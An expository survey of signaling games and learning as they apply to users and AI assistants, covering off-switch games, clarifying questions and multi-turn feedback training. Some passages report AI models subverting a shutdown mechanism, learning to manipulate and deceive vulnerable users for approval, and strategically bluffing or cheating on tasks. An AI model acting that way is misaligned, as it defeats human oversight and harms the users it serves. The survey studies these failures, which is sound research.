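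In each round she draws a ball from the urn for what she wants and says the word on it. The assistant draws a ball from the urn for that word and does what the ball says. Both put their balls back. If the result was right, each also adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from. After a failure they change nothing. The chance of success is one half in the first round, and the next few rounds might go like this:

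| Round | She wants | She says | The assistant | Chance of success next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correcting | "Tidy" | Corrects | 0.514 |
| 2 | Shortening | "Tidy" | Corrects | 0.514 |
| 3 | Shortening | "Polish" | Shortens | 0.556 |
| 4 | Correcting | "Tidy" | Corrects | 0.587 |

After round 3, every urn holds two balls that fit the emerging code and one that doesn't. The players succeed if both draws fit the code or neither does, which has probability 4/9 + 1/9. With *n* fitting balls and one other in each urn, the chance of success is

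$$\frac{n^2+1}{(n+1)^2},$$

which is 0.83 for ten fitting balls and 0.98 for a hundred.

Argiento and colleagues prove that the share of successful rounds tends to 1 with probability 1, and that each of the two codes emerges half the time. The game also has babbling equilibria, but they are unstable under this kind of learning. Once "tidy" happens to mean "correct" slightly more often, each success strengthens the association. The players need to remember only their own successes. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) point out in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* that the players need not know they are playing a communication game.

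### Codes that get stuck

Success is no longer certain with three states. Suppose the user sometimes wants a translation too, and has a third word. She and the assistant may settle into using "tidy" for both shortening and correcting, and the other two words for translating. When the assistant hears "tidy", it shortens half the time and corrects the other half. It always gets translations right, so they succeed in two thirds of rounds.

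Neither the user nor the assistant can raise their success rate alone. If she started using one of the translation words to ask for a correction, the assistant would still translate the text, and the rate would fall to one half. Barrett and Zollman (2008), in *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*, use this example to explain *partial pooling*, in which some signals identify a state and others cover several. They simulate urn learning with 1,000 runs per game and a million rounds per run, and count a run as a failure if its success rate is still below 0.8 at the end.

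| States and signals | Runs that fail |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 21.9% |
| 8 | 59.4% |

Hu and colleagues prove a general version for any number of equally likely states. The chance of success rises on average and converges, possibly to a value below its maximum. A state may end up with several signals, or a signal with several states, but these two flaws can't both occur in the same connected group of states and signals. Every code that meets this condition and gives each state a signal and each signal a state emerges with positive probability.

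Players learn to signal more successfully when they forget some of their past experience. In basic urn learning, a player never removes a ball, so early partial successes keep reinforcing a bad habit. Barrett and Zollman describe a rule that adds two balls after a success and removes one after a failure. With eight states, this rule raises the share of runs in the highest band of success rates from 41 to 89 percent. Three other rules they test, which discard old experience in different ways, also do better than perfect memory.

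A user and an assistant who share a language can escape this problem more easily than the urn players, who have no way to discuss what their signals mean. The user can say "by 'tidy' I mean shorten". But she has to notice the problem first, and if the assistant guesses right two times in three, she may attribute the wrong guesses to ordinary mistakes.

### Signals made of parts

Real requests combine words, and a reader who knows one of two words should still understand half the message. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) uses a game about clothes to show that urn learners don't. One sender signals "dress" or "suit", another signals "red" or "blue", and a receiver must pick the right outfit from four. After enough rounds the receiver does this reliably, and each pair of words carries two bits of information, enough to identify one of four equally likely outfits.

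Suppose the second sender now replaces "red" with "rouge", which the receiver has never heard. "Rouge dress" should still rule out both suits. But the usual receiver has one urn for each pair of words and none for "dress" alone, so it gets no information from the new pair. Half of all messages contain the new word, and each loses two bits, so the average loss is one bit.

Freeborn's "minimalist" receiver has an urn for each word and adds a ball to both words' urns after a success. When it hears "rouge dress", it can still use the urn for "dress", so the average loss is only half a bit. But the urn for "red" contains red dresses and red suits, and the urn for "dress" contains red and blue dresses, so a receiver that drew in proportion to the combined contents would pick the red dress only half the time. Freeborn therefore has the receiver strongly favor the outfit with the most support, which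 makes it a very simple neural network. The puzzle concerns model learners, since Freeborn cites experiments in which people readily learn the parts of a signal and recombine them.

### When her actions are signals too

In Lewis's game the sender only sends signals, but a user who edits a paragraph in front of an assistant both improves the text and shows what kind of text she likes. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two co-authors defined a game for such situations, now usually called an *assistance game*. A human and an assistant both act and share a payoff function, but only the human knows it. Her goal is her type, and anything she does can signal it.

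An earlier approach, *inverse reinforcement learning*, infers a person's goal by assuming that she does whatever is best for the immediate task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that in an assistance game she may do better by choosing an action that is worse for that task but reveals more about her goal.

Suppose a user edits one paragraph of a report and the assistant then edits the rest. Half of users put a weight of 0.9 on shortness and 0.1 on plain wording, and the other half put 0.6 and 0.4. In her paragraph, the user can gain either 2 units of shortness or 1 unit each of shortness and plain wording. In the rest of the report, the assistant can gain either 20 units of shortness or 16 units of each.

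If users make the edit they like best, both kinds shorten, since even the second kind gets more from shortening (1.2) than from the mixed edit (1). The assistant then can't tell from the edit which kind of user it has. On average, it does better by improving both qualities than by only shortening. Improving both is worth 16 to either kind, while only shortening is worth 18 to the first kind and 12 to the second.

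Now suppose the second kind of user makes the mixed edit to teach the assistant. She gives up 0.2 on her own paragraph. The assistant can now tell the two kinds apart, and it shortens only when the user wants it to. The table shows the average total payoff for each combination of habits.

| | Assistant takes the edit at face value | Assistant assumes she is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| User makes the edit she likes best | 17.5 | 16.5 |
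| User teaches | 17.4 | 18.4 |

Teaching works best if both the user and the assistant expect it. The worst outcome comes when the assistant assumes the user is teaching and she isn't. It then takes a shortened paragraph as proof that she cares almost only about length, and the second kind of user gets 13.2 instead of 17.2. If the user is teaching and the assistant interprets her literally, the pair is better off, with an average of 17.4 instead of 16.5. Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan proved in 2019 that literal interpretation is more robust to being wrong about the human in any such game with a shared payoff. An assistant that doesn't know whether a user is choosing her examples carefully should therefore not draw conclusions from what she left out.

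### Paying for an answer

The assistant could also ask her. A clarifying question buys information, and she pays for it with time and attention. If *a* is what the assistant does next and *u* the resulting payoff, an answer is worth

$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_a \mathbb E(u\mid a,\text{answer})\Big]-\max_a \mathbb E(u\mid a).$$

In the editing example with users who don't teach, the assistant can expect 16 without asking. If it asks "Do you mostly want this shorter?", it gets 18 from one kind of user and 16 from the other, an average of 17. The question is therefore worth asking if answering lowers the user's payoff by less than 1. If she answers wrongly one time in ten, the value of her answer falls to 0.7. If she answers wrongly one time in three, her answer is worthless because the assistant would ignore it.

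A question is also worthless if every answer would lead to the same action. Early questions are worth more than late ones. If she has five such reports, an answer is worth 5 before the first report and 1 before the last.

In 2025 Omar Shaikh and colleagues compared conversations between people with logs of people using language models, and found the models three times less likely than people to start a clarification. That may be a fault, and developers can train models to ask more. But a model can draft a paragraph in seconds, and the user's corrections then provide the information a question would have, so guessing first makes sense. It makes much less sense when the assistant is taking an action the user can't undo.

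### Asking permission, and the off switch

Before an action that is hard to undo, the most useful question is whether to go ahead. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) analyzes this question as a test of whether an AI system would let a person stop it. The human is the sender. Her type is what she values and how error-prone her choices are, and her message is a list of comparisons between options, such as preferring one recipe to another. The assistant uses the list to estimate her values and then considers a new action. It can take the action immediately, do nothing, or defer to her.

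An ordinary signaling game ends when the receiver acts. Benavoli and colleagues add a final move. If the assistant has deferred to the human, she either lets it proceed or switches it off. They also assume that the human has *bounded rationality*, meaning that she compares the two options with some random error and may choose wrongly, especially when the options are close in value.

In a simpler example, the assistant proposes to reorganize a user's files. It thinks there is a 0.8 probability that this will help her, with a value of 10, and a 0.2 probability that it will do harm, with a value of −20.

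| | Acts immediately | Defers, she never errs | Defers, she errs 1 time in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant is unsure | 4 | 8 | 6.8 |
| Assistant is certain it will help | 10 | 10 | 9 |

An unsure assistant gains from deferring to the user because she stops it when the plan is bad. Her errors reduce that gain, and if she erred more than one time in three, the assistant would do better to act without asking. An assistant that is already certain has nothing to learn from her, so her errors can only make the outcome worse. Benavoli and colleagues prove the same pattern for their richer model. Deferring is never worse than the alternatives when the human is perfectly rational, but when she makes errors, the assistant defers only if it is uncertain about what she wants and her errors are not too serious.

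If the assistant is certain of what the user wants and the user never errs, the assistant is indifferent between acting and deferring to her. Benavoli and colleagues show that if communication has any cost, the assistant never defers. They conclude that a user who values the off switch should not treat her own messages to the assistant as a cost.

They also replace random error with a threshold below which she can't tell two options apart, and get similar results. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons, an assistant that kept only its best estimate of her values never deferred. Assistants that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, and the choice of approximation made little difference.

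The paper equates not deferring with disabling the off switch, which is too strong for most assistants. An assistant that reorganizes files without asking has not stopped anyone from shutting it down. The paper also assumes that the assistant's only aim is to serve the user's preferences and that both sides start from the same prior. In this setting the user has no reason to lie about her preferences, although with random errors a misleading message can occasionally benefit her in a single round. Benavoli and colleagues leave repeated play to future work.

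Developers usually collect preferences by showing a person two answers and making her pick one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that if the two are incomparable to her, she may pick at random and reverse herself the next time. The assistant will then infer that she makes errors and have less reason to defer to her. Letting her say "I can't choose" would prevent this.

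Benavoli and colleagues also cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several recent models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Uncertainty about the user's wishes gives an assistant a reason to accept shutdown only if it is trying to fulfill those wishes. Benavoli and colleagues therefore also propose giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no success at the task could outweigh it.

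### Reading between the lines

Much of what people convey depends on what they could have said but didn't. The Rational Speech Act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, describes how a listener can work this out. Suppose a user has two drafts of a letter, one clean and one with comments, and asks for "the draft". The phrase fits both, but if she wanted the commented one, she could have said "the commented draft", which fits only that one. If she picks phrases in proportion to how likely a literal listener is to guess right, she says "the draft" every time she wants the clean one and one time in three when she wants the other. The listener can therefore be 75 percent sure that she means the clean one.

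This model covers one message from a speaker who has all the private information. *Collaborative Rational Speech Act* (Estienne, Ben Zenou et al., 2025) extends it to conversations in which both sides have private information. At every turn, each side uses everything said so far to estimate what the other knows. The speaker then chooses a message based on how it would change the listener's estimate of the answer they both need.

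In the simulated card game used to test the method, each card has a letter and a number. One player sees the letters, the other sees the numbers, and they have to find the card marked A1 by taking turns to name a position. Over 500 rounds, the new method found the card more often than versions that treated each message separately. Those versions did not improve as the conversation went on unless they had a hand-written rule about which positions to repeat. Adding that rule to the new method made no difference, which suggests that the method had already learned the same thing from the transcript.

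The second test used 1,878 template-based conversations between a doctor and a patient, with a small language model supplying the initial probabilities. The extension added almost nothing to the one-message model. Both reached the right diagnosis in 8.5 percent of cases, compared with 7.9 percent for the language model alone. Estienne and colleagues suspect that tracking what the patient knew didn't help because the simulated doctor never got a good estimate of it. The method also needs a fixed list of possible messages at each turn, and the computation it requires grows with the number of things one side might know times the number the other might know.

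*LinguaGame* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a few candidate messages instead of listing every possible one. Before each turn, the speaking model chooses an intent, such as refuting a claim, and usually a strategy for it, such as citing the law. It then writes three candidate sentences, and the listening model guesses the intent and strategy behind each. An algorithm adjusts the speaker's choice and the listener's interpretation toward an equilibrium in which both score higher when the guesses are right. The speaker then uses the candidate that ranks highest. The method does not require retraining the models.

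Ye and colleagues applied the method to 50 simulated court cases and 50 debates. The speakers in these are opponents, but they still need to understand each other's arguments. Eight graduate students in law and linguistics rated the dialogues from 1 to 5.

| | Standard models | With intents and strategies only | With the signaling game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.13 | 4.20 | 4.39 |
| Conciseness | 3.59 | 3.71 | 4.16 |
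| Quality of argument | 3.23 | 3.29 | 3.88 |
| Tactics | 3.34 | 3.39 | 4.01 |

The middle column shows that most of the improvement came from selecting sentences through the game. The game changed the choice of sentence in only 16.8 percent of turns. In a sample of 1,000 such changes, the raters preferred the new sentence 78.1 percent of the time and the original 9.5 percent. When another language model picked the best of the three candidates instead, at most 51.2 percent of its changes were improvements.

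These are good results for model-to-model dialogue, but no human took part. The listener that guessed the intents was the same kind of model as the speaker, and a sentence that is clear to it may be less clear to a person.

### Shorter names for familiar things

People who repeatedly talk about the same things develop their own short names for them. In a 1986 experiment by Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs, one person described abstract figures so that a partner could put them in order, and each pair did this six times. Speakers used about 40 words per figure the first time and about 8 the last. A long description of someone skating with outstretched arms might end up as "the ice skater". According to Lewis's theory, such a name works because it means whatever both sides expect it to mean, and the earlier rounds created that expectation.

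Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi tested in 2024 whether models that handle both text and images also shorten their descriptions over repeated interaction. Some models could follow a partner whose descriptions grew shorter, but they didn't shorten their own unless instructed to. Newer models may behave differently, and Hua, Artzi and a colleague reported in 2025 that additional training can get models to shorten their descriptions.

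An assistant that refers to "the revised quarterly budget spreadsheet with the corrected travel costs" for the tenth time makes the user read ten words where three would do. But a short name works only for participants in the conversation where it arose. If she starts a new conversation with an assistant that has no memory of the last one, "the travel budget" may refer to nothing or, worse, to a different file.

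### How long two honest parties need to agree

Suppose the user and the assistant understand each other perfectly and want the same thing, but disagree about how likely her project is to finish on time. The assistant has read all the project's records, and the user knows the people involved. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people who start with the same prior and update by Bayes' rule must have equal estimates if each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

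Aumann's theorem doesn't say how long reaching that point takes. Suppose they take turns announcing their honest estimates of some number *X* between 0 and 1. Let *Mₜ* be the estimate in turn *t*. Whoever speaks next has heard *Mₜ* and could simply repeat it, so any change must reduce the expected squared error. By the rules for conditional expectations, the reduction is exactly the expected squared change:

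$$\mathbb E(X-M_t)^2-\mathbb E(X-M_{t+1})^2=\mathbb E(M_{t+1}-M_t)^2.$$

The error of the first estimate is at most 1/4. If successive estimates differ by more than *ε* with a probability above *δ*, that turn lowers the error by more than *δε*². This can happen fewer than

$$\frac{1}{4\,\delta\,\varepsilon^2}$$

times. To have estimates within 0.1 of each other with a probability of 90 percent, they need at most about 250 turns, and to get within 0.2 they need at most about 62. These are worst cases. The bound depends only on the required precision, however much each of them knows. Scott Aaronson proved a result of this form in 2005.

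Few users apply Bayes' rule exactly, and a user and an assistant don't share a prior in any obvious sense. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel, Varun Gupta and Aaron Roth get the same kind of bound from a weaker assumption. They consider many conversations over time and require each party to be *calibrated*. When the user gives an event a 70 percent chance, it should happen about 70 percent of the time, even counting only the cases where the assistant had just said 50 percent. Anyone with a record of past conversations can check this. They also show that if she announces only the action she would now take, instead of a probability, the number of turns until agreement still doesn't depend on how many outcomes are possible.

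Agreement doesn't guarantee that the user and assistant have combined what they know. Suppose a program works only if exactly one of two settings is on, the assistant can see one setting and the user the other, and each setting is equally likely to be on or off. Both honestly put the chance that the program works at 50 percent, so they agree from the first turn. Yet if either had said whether their setting was on, the other could have worked out the answer. Good calibration doesn't guarantee that they combine their information either. If the user speaks first and is well calibrated, an assistant that always repeats her number is as well calibrated as she is. They agree immediately, but the assistant uses nothing it read in the project's records.

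## How players learn, and what training on whole conversations does

In the equilibria described so far, each player knows the other's strategy. But a user who has just switched to a new assistant doesn't know how often it bluffs, and its developer doesn't know how she will react to a refusal. Both have to find out by trying things. Whether they reach an equilibrium depends on how each side learns, and on whether the other side is also learning or already takes that learning into account when it plans.

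### Trying signals that nobody sends

Many equilibria in signaling games survive only because of what the receiver would believe after a signal that nobody sends. Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games*, point out that learners sometimes send such signals to see what happens. In their model, large populations of senders and receivers meet at random and learn only from their own encounters. Newcomers steadily replace those who leave, and patient newcomers experiment with different signals.

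Their opening example fits a user who can either tell an assistant her purpose or say nothing about it. If she says nothing, her payoff is 0. If she states a purpose, her payoff depends on who she is and how the assistant reacts.

| | Assistant helps | Assistant refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | 2 | −2 |
| Impostor | 1 | −3 |

Professionals and impostors are equally common. The assistant gains 2 by helping a professional, loses 1 by helping an impostor and gets 0 by refusing, so it helps if the probability that the user is a professional is above one third. In one equilibrium, nobody states a purpose because the assistant would assume that anyone who did was an impostor. The intuitive criterion doesn't rule out this equilibrium, since an impostor could also gain from stating a purpose if the assistant then helped.

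Fudenberg and He then let one professional, one impostor and one assistant play repeatedly. Each user starts out believing that the chance of getting help is 0.48. A professional who cares only about the present expects to lose about 0.1 by stating her purpose, so she never does, and never learns whether the assistant would have helped. A patient professional reasons that she would lose 2 only once if refused, but could gain 2 in every later round if helped.

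With the starting beliefs the paper uses, a professional who values each round at 92 percent of the one before is patient enough to state her purpose, get a refusal and try again. An equally patient impostor doesn't try, because she has less to gain and more to lose. The assistant sees what both did after each round. It starts with a probability of 1/4 that someone who states a purpose is a professional. After the first round the probability is 2/5, and the assistant helps from then on.

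One type is more *compatible* with a signal than another if the signal is strictly best for the first type whenever it is at least as good as any alternative for the second. Fudenberg and He prove that the more compatible type experiments with the signal at least as often. Experienced receivers who see the signal therefore don't lower the odds of that type relative to the other. In the beer-quiche game, the strong type is more compatible with beer, so the equilibrium in which both types eat quiche can't last among patient learners. *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games* (2017) studies learners whose initial beliefs reflect what they know about each other's payoffs. *Player-Compatible Learning and Player-Compatible Equilibrium* (2017) extends compatibility to other kinds of games.

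Players matched at random in a large population have no reason to influence a partner's later behavior, but a user and her regular assistant do. The argument also depends on players staying in the game long enough to experiment many times, and few users will put up with repeated refusals just to find out how an assistant interprets their explanations.

Training an assistant raises the same problem, because training can reinforce a reply only if the model sometimes produces it. Suppose a model says "I don't know" once in 10,000 answers and each training step uses 1,000 answers. About nine in ten steps will contain no such answer, so the model may keep guessing even if raters would have preferred "I don't know".

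### What gradient methods reach

Fudenberg and He's learners apply Bayes' rule, but training usually shifts the probabilities of a model's choices in whatever direction raises the reward. Sahitaj and colleagues tested four such *first-order* methods, including PPO, a common algorithm for training language models, on one-round signaling games.

Success depended mostly on whether the equilibrium was *strict*, meaning that each type of sender would lose by switching signals and the receiver would lose by responding differently to any signal. In five kinds of game with strict equilibria, nearly every run reached one. In games with several pooling equilibria and no separating one, between 48 and 98 percent of runs reached an equilibrium, depending on the method and the starting point. Sahitaj and colleagues also prove that, in games with as many signals as types, an equilibrium that uses every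 signal meets a formal condition for attracting nearby learners if and only if it is strict. Two of the standard methods converge to any equilibrium that meets this condition if they start close enough to it.

In a small version of Kreps and Wilson's reputation game, the equilibrium requires randomizing. Three of the four methods, including PPO, never reached it. The fourth, which adds a look-ahead step to each update, reached it in every run, typically within 40 to 70 steps. With four types instead of two, this method needed a median of about 9,900 steps from starting points near the equilibrium, and 18 percent of its runs from random starting points failed.

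The two-round "sure" example suggests why randomizing is hard to learn. In equilibrium, a patient strategic assistant gets the same expected payoff whether it bluffs or admits doubt, so it has no incentive to correct its bluffing rate if the rate drifts. If it bluffs more, a user who has learned this stops relying on it after an error, and admitting doubt becomes the better choice. If it then bluffs less, she goes back to relying on it after errors, and bluffing becomes the better choice again. Their strategies can cycle around the equilibrium indefinitely.

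In the one-round version, by contrast, strategic assistants bluff on every hard question and would do worse if they did anything else. The theorem requires equal numbers of types and signals, so it doesn't cover this game, but the same logic should apply. If so, training leads to constant bluffing more easily than to occasional bluffing.

Players can start out badly even in a game with an obvious solution. In another example by Sahitaj and colleagues, a sender gets 1.5 for sending the honest signal and 1 more if the receiver picks the action that matches her type, and the receiver gets 1 for a match. Suppose every sender lies at first and the receiver reads every signal backward. Each type of sender would gain 0.5 by becoming honest, but the receiver would lose 1 at each signal by reading it literally. Added together, these incentives point away from the honest equilibrium, so the usual proofs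 that learning converges from any starting point don't apply. All four methods still reached the honest equilibrium in the experiments.

Language models are much harder to train than these small tables of probabilities. In *GTAlign*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a prisoner's dilemma, a bargaining game and a signaling game, and the rewards fluctuated widely and never settled.

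### A partner who knows how you learn

Suppose only one side learns by trial and error, and the other side, the planner, knows this. A learning rule is *no-regret* if, over a long game, the learner earns on average almost as much as the best single action would have earned. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove that a planner can always get nearly its Stackelberg payoff from such a learner without convincing anyone that it is committed to a strategy. The planner plays the strategy it would have committed to, and the learner adapts to the results.

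In the "sure" example without honest assistants, an assistant facing a user who learns from results could bluff on slightly less than half of the hard questions and benefit almost as much as it would with commitment. The user's average gain would be close to zero.

Changing behavior over time doesn't help the planner if the learner has only two options. In the earlier example of delegated tasks, the user gains 3 from honest work and loses 7 from dishonest work. Suppose she keeps relying on the assistant as long as her running total isn't negative. The assistant can then work honestly on 700 tasks and cheat on the next 300, which brings her total back to zero. It earns 1 for each honest task and 2 for each dishonest one, an average of 1.3, which is the same as it would get by cheating on a random 30 percent of tasks.

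The planner can do better with three options. In this variant of an example by Deng and colleagues, each cell gives the planner's payoff first and the learner's second.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but a learner who expected Bottom would play Middle. With commitment, the planner therefore gets at most 0. Suppose instead that the learner always picks the option with the best total so far, and that the planner plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The learner plays Left for the first 500 rounds and gains 50 points. It keeps playing Left for another 50 rounds, until it has lost those points, and then switches to Right. Middle would now be the best choice, but its total fell by 500 points in the first half and takes the entire second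 half to recover. The planner collects 2 in each of the last 450 rounds.

The learner has no regret by the usual standard, because it earned 0 in total and no single option would have earned more. But in the 450 rounds when it played Right, Middle would have earned it 450. A *no-swap-regret* rule also protects against this kind of loss. It ensures that, in the rounds when the learner chose any given option, no other option would have done much better. Deng and colleagues prove that a planner can't get more than its Stackelberg payoff from a learner that uses such a rule. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2005 how to turn any no-regret rule into a no-swap-regret rule.

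Many popular learning algorithms choose the action with the best total payoff so far, apart from some randomness, and can be exploited in this way. Finding the best way to exploit a learner can be computationally intractable, according to *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025), but a planner can gain without the best plan. A person who judges an assistant by its record over several years is in a similar position to the learner in the table if the provider changes the assistant's behavior and she keeps giving the old record full weight.

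### Slowing the response

The learner can also be the more powerful player, such as a shop that adjusts its prices to what each customer buys. Customers who expect this have a reason to mislead the shop. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) show in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* that the learner can reduce this incentive by waiting before it acts on what it has seen.

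Take a keen user from the meal-box example, who values a box at 10, and suppose that she values each week at 90 percent of the one before. The shop offers her a box for 7. If she refuses, she gives up a gain of 3 now, but the shop concludes that she is a casual user and later charges her 4 every week instead of 10. If the lower price starts *D* weeks from now, it is worth

$$\frac{6\times 0.9^{D}}{1-0.9}=60\times 0.9^{D}$$

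to her today. With a delay of one week that is 54, so she refuses. With a delay of 29 weeks it is 2.8, and she buys.

In general, suppose that payoffs in each round lie between 0 and 1 and that the customer values each round at *γ* times the one before. To make sure that she never gives up more than *ε* in any round to mislead the learner, Haghtalab and colleagues set the delay at

$$D=\left\lceil\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}\right\rceil .$$

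For *ε* = 0.1, this is 47 rounds if *γ* is 0.9 and 691 if *γ* is 0.99. The learner must also tolerate small distortions, because a nearly indifferent customer may still answer misleadingly.

The learner makes avoidable mistakes while it waits. The crude way to handle a delay of *D* rounds is to run *D* separate copies of a learning algorithm in turn, which can multiply the loss from learning by *D*. Haghtalab and colleagues do much better by collecting responses in batches and planning each batch to be informative. When a seller sets a price without knowing demand, the delay then adds only a fixed amount to the loss, roughly proportional to how far ahead customers look.

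All of this depends on the customer being impatient, which the strategic film viewers in Cen and colleagues' model are not.

Assistants that are retrained every few months already learn from ratings in batches and after a delay. A user who gives misleading ratings today may not benefit for months, if her ratings matter at all. A memory feature responds within minutes, which gives her a much stronger reason to manage what the assistant learns about her. An organized group that wants to influence the next version may be patient enough that neither delay deters it.

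### Rewarding the whole conversation

Developers have often trained assistants by asking people which of two replies they prefer and rewarding the kind they choose. A rater who sees only the next reply may mark down a clarifying question because it doesn't answer anything. Suppose a model can draft a letter immediately and get it right 60 percent of the time, or ask a question first and get it right 90 percent of the time. If a correct letter is worth 10 to the user and the effort of answering the question subtracts 1, drafting immediately is worth 6 on average and asking first is worth 8. But the benefit of asking appears only in the following turn.

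Rewarding the final result avoids this error and creates another problem, *credit assignment*. If a conversation of ten turns ends badly, the trainer has to find out which turn was at fault. In principle, a message *m* after history *h* deserves credit for how much it changes the expected reward *R* of the whole conversation:

$$A(h,m)=\mathbb E(R\mid h,m)-\mathbb E(R\mid h).$$

If the model asks first half the time, its average is 7, so the question gets a credit of 1 and the immediate draft a credit of −1. One conversation is weak evidence about these averages, because each letter is either right or wrong. The difference between 8 and 6 reaches twice its standard error after about 33 conversations of each kind. In practice, a trainer can't collect that many real conversations from the same history, because long histories almost never repeat.

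Lior Shani and colleagues made an early attempt at the problem in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), using preferences between whole conversations. Such preferences may not fit any score because they can be circular. For example, raters might prefer brief conversations to thorough ones, thorough to chatty, and chatty to brief, each by 60 to 40. Shani and colleagues therefore train the model against itself to find an equilibrium, a way of conversing that no alternative would beat in more than half of comparisons. In the example, that means using each style a third of the time. They prove that their method converges to such an equilibrium, and it beat single-turn training in simulated lessons between a teacher and a student. Both players in this game are copies of the assistant, and the user doesn't adapt to either.

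*CollabLLM* (2025), by Shirley Wu and colleagues, estimates the value of a reply by *forward sampling*. A second language model repeatedly plays the user for the next few turns, and the reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations. The score combines success at the task with how well the assistant engages the user, minus a penalty for length. In a study with 201 people, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and reduced the time they spent by 10.4 percent. These results are better evidence than scores from simulated conversations, because the model could have learned to suit only the simulator.

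Simulated users usually answer whatever the assistant asks, but real users may leave instead. In the letter example, suppose that some users leave after spending the effort to read a question. If 15 percent leave, asking is worth 6.65 and still beats drafting. If 25 percent leave, asking is worth 5.75, which is less than drafting, and a model trained with a simulator that never leaves would have learned to ask when it should draft.

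Real users also change their behavior when the assistant changes. If it always asks questions, people may put less thought into their first message, and immediate drafts would then succeed less than 60 percent of the time. Questions would look more useful in the next round of data. The developer couldn't tell from that data alone whether users already needed the questions or came to need them because the assistant kept asking.

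Zhu and colleagues have their model reason about the user's possible reactions by writing out a payoff matrix before it replies. The user may ask vaguely or in detail, and the model may answer directly, ask for clarification, or answer and add a question that takes the conversation further. In their illustration, the user and the model each get a payoff of 1 when the question is vague and the answer direct, and 3 when the question is detailed and the model answers with a follow-up question. The model loses 1 at first by asking for clarification, but doing so can lead the user to the better outcome.

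The model then picks the pair of actions with the highest mutual welfare, and training rewards it by the same kind of measure,

$$W=\sqrt{U\times L},$$

where *U* is the user's welfare and *L* the model's. If *U* is 0.9 and *L* is 0.4, *W* is 0.6, whereas 0.65 for each gives 0.65, so the formula favors balance. The user's welfare is half answer quality, with the rest depending on length and on how long the model reasons. For the model, quality counts for 40 percent, length for 20 percent, and correct use of the game-theoretic format for the other 40.

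A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 4.9 percent higher than the baselines on answer quality and 7.2 percent higher on mutual welfare, on the kinds of task it had trained on. On three other datasets the gains were 7.4 and 10.5 percent, and people who tried the model reported 11.3 percent higher satisfaction. The quality and satisfaction figures are more convincing than the welfare figures, because the welfare measure rewards writing payoff matrices, which the model was trained to do.

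The reward also comes from a single reply, so the user's reaction exists only in the matrix the model writes. If the model is wrong about how people respond to questions, the reward doesn't correct it. A provider can also edit the matrix while the model is generating its answer. When Zhu and colleagues lowered the user's payoffs for longer replies, as if she paid by the word, the model switched from a clarifying question to a direct answer. This control is convenient, but it means the provider decides what counts as mutual benefit.

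### Users whose approval is easy to win

Developers can also let users rate conversations directly, for example with a thumbs-up. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested what language models learn from such feedback, using simulated users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and booking assistance. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who rewarded such behavior. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to recognize and target them while treating the others properly.

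Rewarding approval encourages this, and a developer might not notice. For example, suppose that 60 percent of ordinary users and 50 percent of vulnerable users approve of honest answers, while 10 percent of ordinary users and 95 percent of vulnerable users approve of manipulative ones.

| How the model behaves | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 59.8% |
| Manipulates everyone | 11.7% |
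| Manipulates only the vulnerable 2% | 60.7% |

Targeting raises approval by less than one percentage point, which would look like an ordinary small improvement. A test with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36 percent chance of including no vulnerable users.

In signaling-game terms, vulnerable users reveal their type through what they write, and the model conditions its behavior on that signal. A longer conversation gives the model more evidence of the user's type. The model can learn to do this without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever earned approval in similar conversations.

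Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by adding safety training and having another model filter out bad conversations. Both helped in some settings and backfired in others, where the model learned subtler forms of manipulation. The users were simulated and the researchers decided which of them were vulnerable, so the study can't show how common such users are. It does show that a model can win approval from most users and still manipulate the rest.

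### How language models play repeated games

Researchers have also put existing models into repeated games to see whether they act like strategic players. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Elif Akata and colleagues had models play ten-round games against each other, against simple strategies and against people. GPT-4 did well in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, but after a partner had defected once, it kept defecting, even if the partner cooperated from then on.

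GPT-4 did worse in a game where both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different option. People often solve this by taking turns. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favorite, although it could predict that the other player would alternate. It coordinated better when the researchers had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own. Its failure to use these predictions unprompted is hard to reconcile with a player that picks the best response to its beliefs.

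In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) checked their own earlier results on seven models and withdrew several. One came from a 15-round prisoner's dilemma in which each player scores 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 5 for defecting against a cooperator. They had compared the models with players who know when the game will end, for whom the theory predicts defection throughout, but nobody had told the models how many rounds there would be.

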